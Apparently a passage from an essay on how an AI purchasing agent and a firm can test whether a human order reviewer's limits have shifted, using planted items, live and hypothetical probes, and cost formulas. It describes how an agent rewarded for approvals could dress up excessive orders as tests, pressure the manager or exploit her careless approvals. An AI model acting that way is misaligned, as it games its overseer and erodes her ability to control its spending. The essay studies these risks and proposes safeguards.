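Alain and colleagues generated new loops from the old program rather than replaying the old ones, which listeners might have recognized. A firm that has kept last year's version of its agent could similarly give it current requests and mix its drafts with the new agent's, so the manager would have no old order to remember. With either method, a changed verdict could mean that her limit has moved or that she has stopped reading, and planted items help distinguish the two.

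### Planted items with known answers

Every day, many airports use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. The screener has to spot the threat and gets feedback on the result. Real threats are too rare to provide that feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images on average. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

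The measurement depends on how realistic the planted images are. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them and found that 34% looked artificial in some way or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items projected among loose objects in a tray and 8% for items projected into bags. If screeners learn to look for signs of planting, their scores could rise while they still miss real weapons. A manager could similarly learn that every planted invoice has an odd address.

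Planted items therefore need maintenance. TSA uses screeners' results to replace images that are too easy and to reconsider those that may be unrealistically hard. But GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results for 2013. TSA blamed new X-ray machines whose software was incompatible with the planted images and older machines that could not send results automatically. It also had no process to check that every airport had reported.

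A planted item must have a known answer, so it can't reveal an unknown limit. It is only useful for estimating how many bad orders the reviewer catches. The dangerous command in Anthropic's coding study was a planted item, so it did not show what the testers wanted from their coding agent.

### When a live probe pays

A firm needs to know how often its reviewer approves carelessly before it can decide whether to use live probes. Let q be the chance that the manager's limit has risen since the agent last had good evidence about it. If it has, she approves the probe, and the firm gains V from the larger orders it can now place, after paying for her time. If it hasn't, the firm loses the reviewing cost c. There is also a chance a that she carelessly approves the unwanted order, which causes harm H. The probe pays if

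qV > (1 − q)(c + aH).

If q is 5% and V is $2,400, the left side is $120, and the probe pays if c + aH is below about $126 ($120 divided by 0.95). If her time costs $20 and an unwanted order costs the firm $2,000, as in earlier examples, a must be below about 5.3%.

The condition also gives the smallest q at which a probe is worthwhile, (c + aH)/(V + c + aH). The table shows how long the agent should wait after its last good evidence before probing, if the manager's limit rises on average once every 5,000 orders.

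| Probe | c + aH | Smallest worthwhile q | Wait at 50 orders a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be carried out | $20 | 0.8% | Under 1 week |
| Live, 5% careless approval | $120 | 4.8% | 5 weeks |
| Live, 20% careless approval | $420 | 14.9% | 16 weeks |
| Live, 86% careless approval | $1,740 | 42% | Over a year |

The last row uses the approval rate of Anthropic's testers. For a dangerous command, H would be far more than $2,000, so the wait would be even longer. A reviewer's habit of approving is therefore a reason to use probes that cannot be carried out.

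Careless approval also makes the verdict less informative. If q is 5% and the manager carelessly approves 5% of unwanted orders, then after an approval the probability that her limit has risen is only 51%. If she carelessly approves 20% of them, it is only 21%. The formula therefore overstates the value of a single probe, and the agent should repeat the probe before it starts sending larger orders.

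The firm can estimate a with planted items, but slowly. By the rule of three, the manager would have to catch about 60 in a row before the firm could be confident that she misses fewer than 5%. At one planted item a week, this would take more than a year.

A firm can reduce the risk by asking about a hypothetical order first. Suppose the manager says yes 90% of the time if her limit has risen and 20% of the time if it hasn't. A yes then raises q from 5% to 19%, which is enough to justify a live probe even with 20% careless approval. About three-quarters of the questions would get a no, and the agent would not need to place a real order after those. This assumes that a careless yes to the question doesn't make a careless approval of the order more likely.

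### Could the manager just say so?

The fifth premise of the argument was that the agent has no other way to learn of a preference shift. A manager who learns of a budget cut can announce her new limit, which makes a probe unnecessary. But she can't announce a change she hasn't noticed, and she may not know what the agent is holding back. If the firm hires an engineer who can inspect second-hand machines, for example, she has no reason to mention it to an agent that has stopped proposing them.

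The agent can take the initiative by asking. Liang and colleagues prove a second proposition about their personal assistant, which covers questions asked before it acts. They call a request ambiguous if even the best choice, given what the assistant knows, has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. Suppose a share γ of T requests is ambiguous and the user's preferences don't change. An assistant that never asks makes a number of mistakes proportional to γT. If it asks k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question has m possible answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly, the number of mistakes on those requests is at most proportional to

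γT / mᵏ.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 orders are ambiguous and each question has four possible answers. Leaving constants aside, asking one question per ambiguous order reduces 300 mistakes to 75, asking two reduces them to about 19, and asking three to about 5. Adding corrections after the assistant acts gives a combined bound proportional to K + γT/mᵏ, where K is the number of preference shifts, γ is the fraction of orders that are ambiguous, T is the total number of orders, m is the number of possible answers to each question, and k is the number of questions per ambiguous order.

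In the experiments, too, assistants that could ask beforehand got far more of their first tasks right than those that could not. But after the simulated users' preferences changed, the assistant that could ask only beforehand rarely did so, because its old notes seemed to cover each request. This explains its poor score in the second robot test.

An agent that asks only when it is unsure will therefore miss the shifts that leave it confidently wrong, so it should also ask some questions on a schedule, however confident it is. Once a quarter, for example, the purchasing agent could list the kinds of order it is holding back and ask the manager whether she would now accept any of them. The list would also show her what the agent believes. Reddy and colleagues see the same advantage in imagined behaviour, which lets the user inspect what the reward model has learned before the system acts.

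Her answers may still differ from her decisions. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Research on the door-in-the-face technique found a related gap. Someone using this technique makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. The University at Buffalo (2012) gives the example of asking for a $500 loan and then for $20. Researchers there found that the technique got people to agree to the smaller request but was far less successful at getting them to hand over the money.

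This is indirect evidence, since the people had just refused a larger request and may have agreed out of politeness. But a manager may also agree out of politeness when she says she would approve a $12,000 machine and no money is at stake. A live probe reduces this risk because her approval commits the firm to buying the machine. For harmful actions, the firm may have to accept the less reliable hypothetical answer.

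### Probes that move the limit

One objection to probes is that a vetoed proposal can influence the manager's next decision, as in the door-in-the-face technique. If the agent proposes a $15,000 machine, gets a veto and then proposes one for $12,000, the manager may approve the second because it looks like a concession. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues introduced the technique in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975). About 45 years later, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues directly replicated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and found similarly high rates of compliance.

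The binary search described earlier follows this pattern, because each refusal leads to a smaller request. The agent could therefore overestimate the manager's real limit. Levari and colleagues' experiments suggest a bias in the same direction. When blue dots became common, people called fewer dots blue, so a manager who sees many excessive orders might object less to moderate ones.

The agent can limit this bias by probing in random order, leaving time between related probes, and never following a refusal with a cheaper version of the same order. It can also measure the bias by randomly choosing which $11,000 orders to submit after a vetoed probe and which to submit without one. Any difference in approval shows how much the probe influenced her.

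Repeated probes might change what the manager wants as well as what she approves. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a person whose tastes move towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes:

new p ∝ p + η(p·q)q.

Here p describes her tastes and q describes the item, both scaled to length 1. The product p·q measures how much she likes the item, from −1 to 1, and η sets how strongly each item affects her. If η is 0.1, showing her the same item ten times raises a mild liking of 0.5 to 0.83 and strengthens a mild dislike of −0.5 to −0.83. An agent that kept proposing second-hand machines would then record a preference shift that its own probes had caused.

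Dean and Morgenstern show how to choose a varied mix of items that leaves people's tastes roughly unchanged, if the available items are diverse enough. For the purchasing agent, this favours varied probes over repeated ones. But they assume that seeing items changes people's tastes, and their model concerns things people consume, such as news and films. A manager who checks a draft order for a minute may be much less affected.

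### Deception, pressure and fatigue

An unlabelled probe misleads the reviewer about why she is seeing it. If she approves a live probe for a useful machine, the firm gets the machine, so the agent has concealed only its reason for asking. A planted invoice is more serious because it contains a false claim. A firm can tell her in advance that it uses tests, get her agreement, and reveal each test after her verdict. Airport screening comes close to this, since screeners get feedback on planted images. Knowing about the tests may make her read more carefully, which probably helps the firm but means the tests no longer measure her former habits.

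The firm can also have its auditors create the fake invoices, so that everything the agent submits is genuine. Otherwise, anyone who caught the agent submitting a fake invoice would have to work out whether it was a test or a fraud.

An agent could also use permission to probe as an excuse to pressure the manager. If it gains reward from large approved orders, it could describe every excessive order as a test of the limit. The firm can reduce this incentive by withholding reward for approved probes and requiring the agent to record, before each one, what it expects and how either verdict would change its estimate of the limit. After a veto, the agent should not submit the same probe again for a fixed period, so that it cannot exploit an inconsistent manager by asking repeatedly. Hypothetical cases give the agent the least opportunity for this because no order is placed when the manager approves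 one.

Probes also take up the reviewer's time. The contractor who rated imagined clips for Rahtz and colleagues needed about 90 seconds per clip. Alain and colleagues kept their sessions short because they expected tired listeners to give worse ratings. But one good probe can replace many routine reviews. In the earlier example with two possible limits, a verdict on a $10,000 order carried about as much information as twenty or more verdicts on $5,000 orders. The firm could let some small orders through without review and spend the time on probes, as long as mistakes on small orders are cheap and easy to reverse.

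### Who should choose the probes

The agent is best placed to identify which verdicts it can't predict, so it can find efficient questions. But it can't be relied on to find errors in predictions it is confident about, and if it is rewarded for approvals, it may choose probes that are likely to pass. The manager knows about the new engineer and next year's budget, so she can raise cases the agent would never consider. She can't test her own attention, though, because she would know which items she had planted.

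A third party, such as the firm's auditors, can plant items without either of them knowing. The TSA's experience gives some support for this. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that a later GAO review compared two TSA offices that ran secret tests. The Inspections office chose its tests from risk assessments and got good-quality results, while Security Operations relied mostly on professional judgement and could not ensure the quality of its results. The offices also tested different things, so independence may not explain the difference in quality.

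The agent, the auditors and the manager can divide the work. The agent lists the kinds of order it is holding back, with its prediction for each. The auditors draw some probes from the list at random, add planted items and repeats, and keep the answers. The manager, as principal, decides how many probes she will accept and which actions nobody may test live. If an assistant reviews orders for her, he should agree to the tests too, since her consent doesn't cover him.
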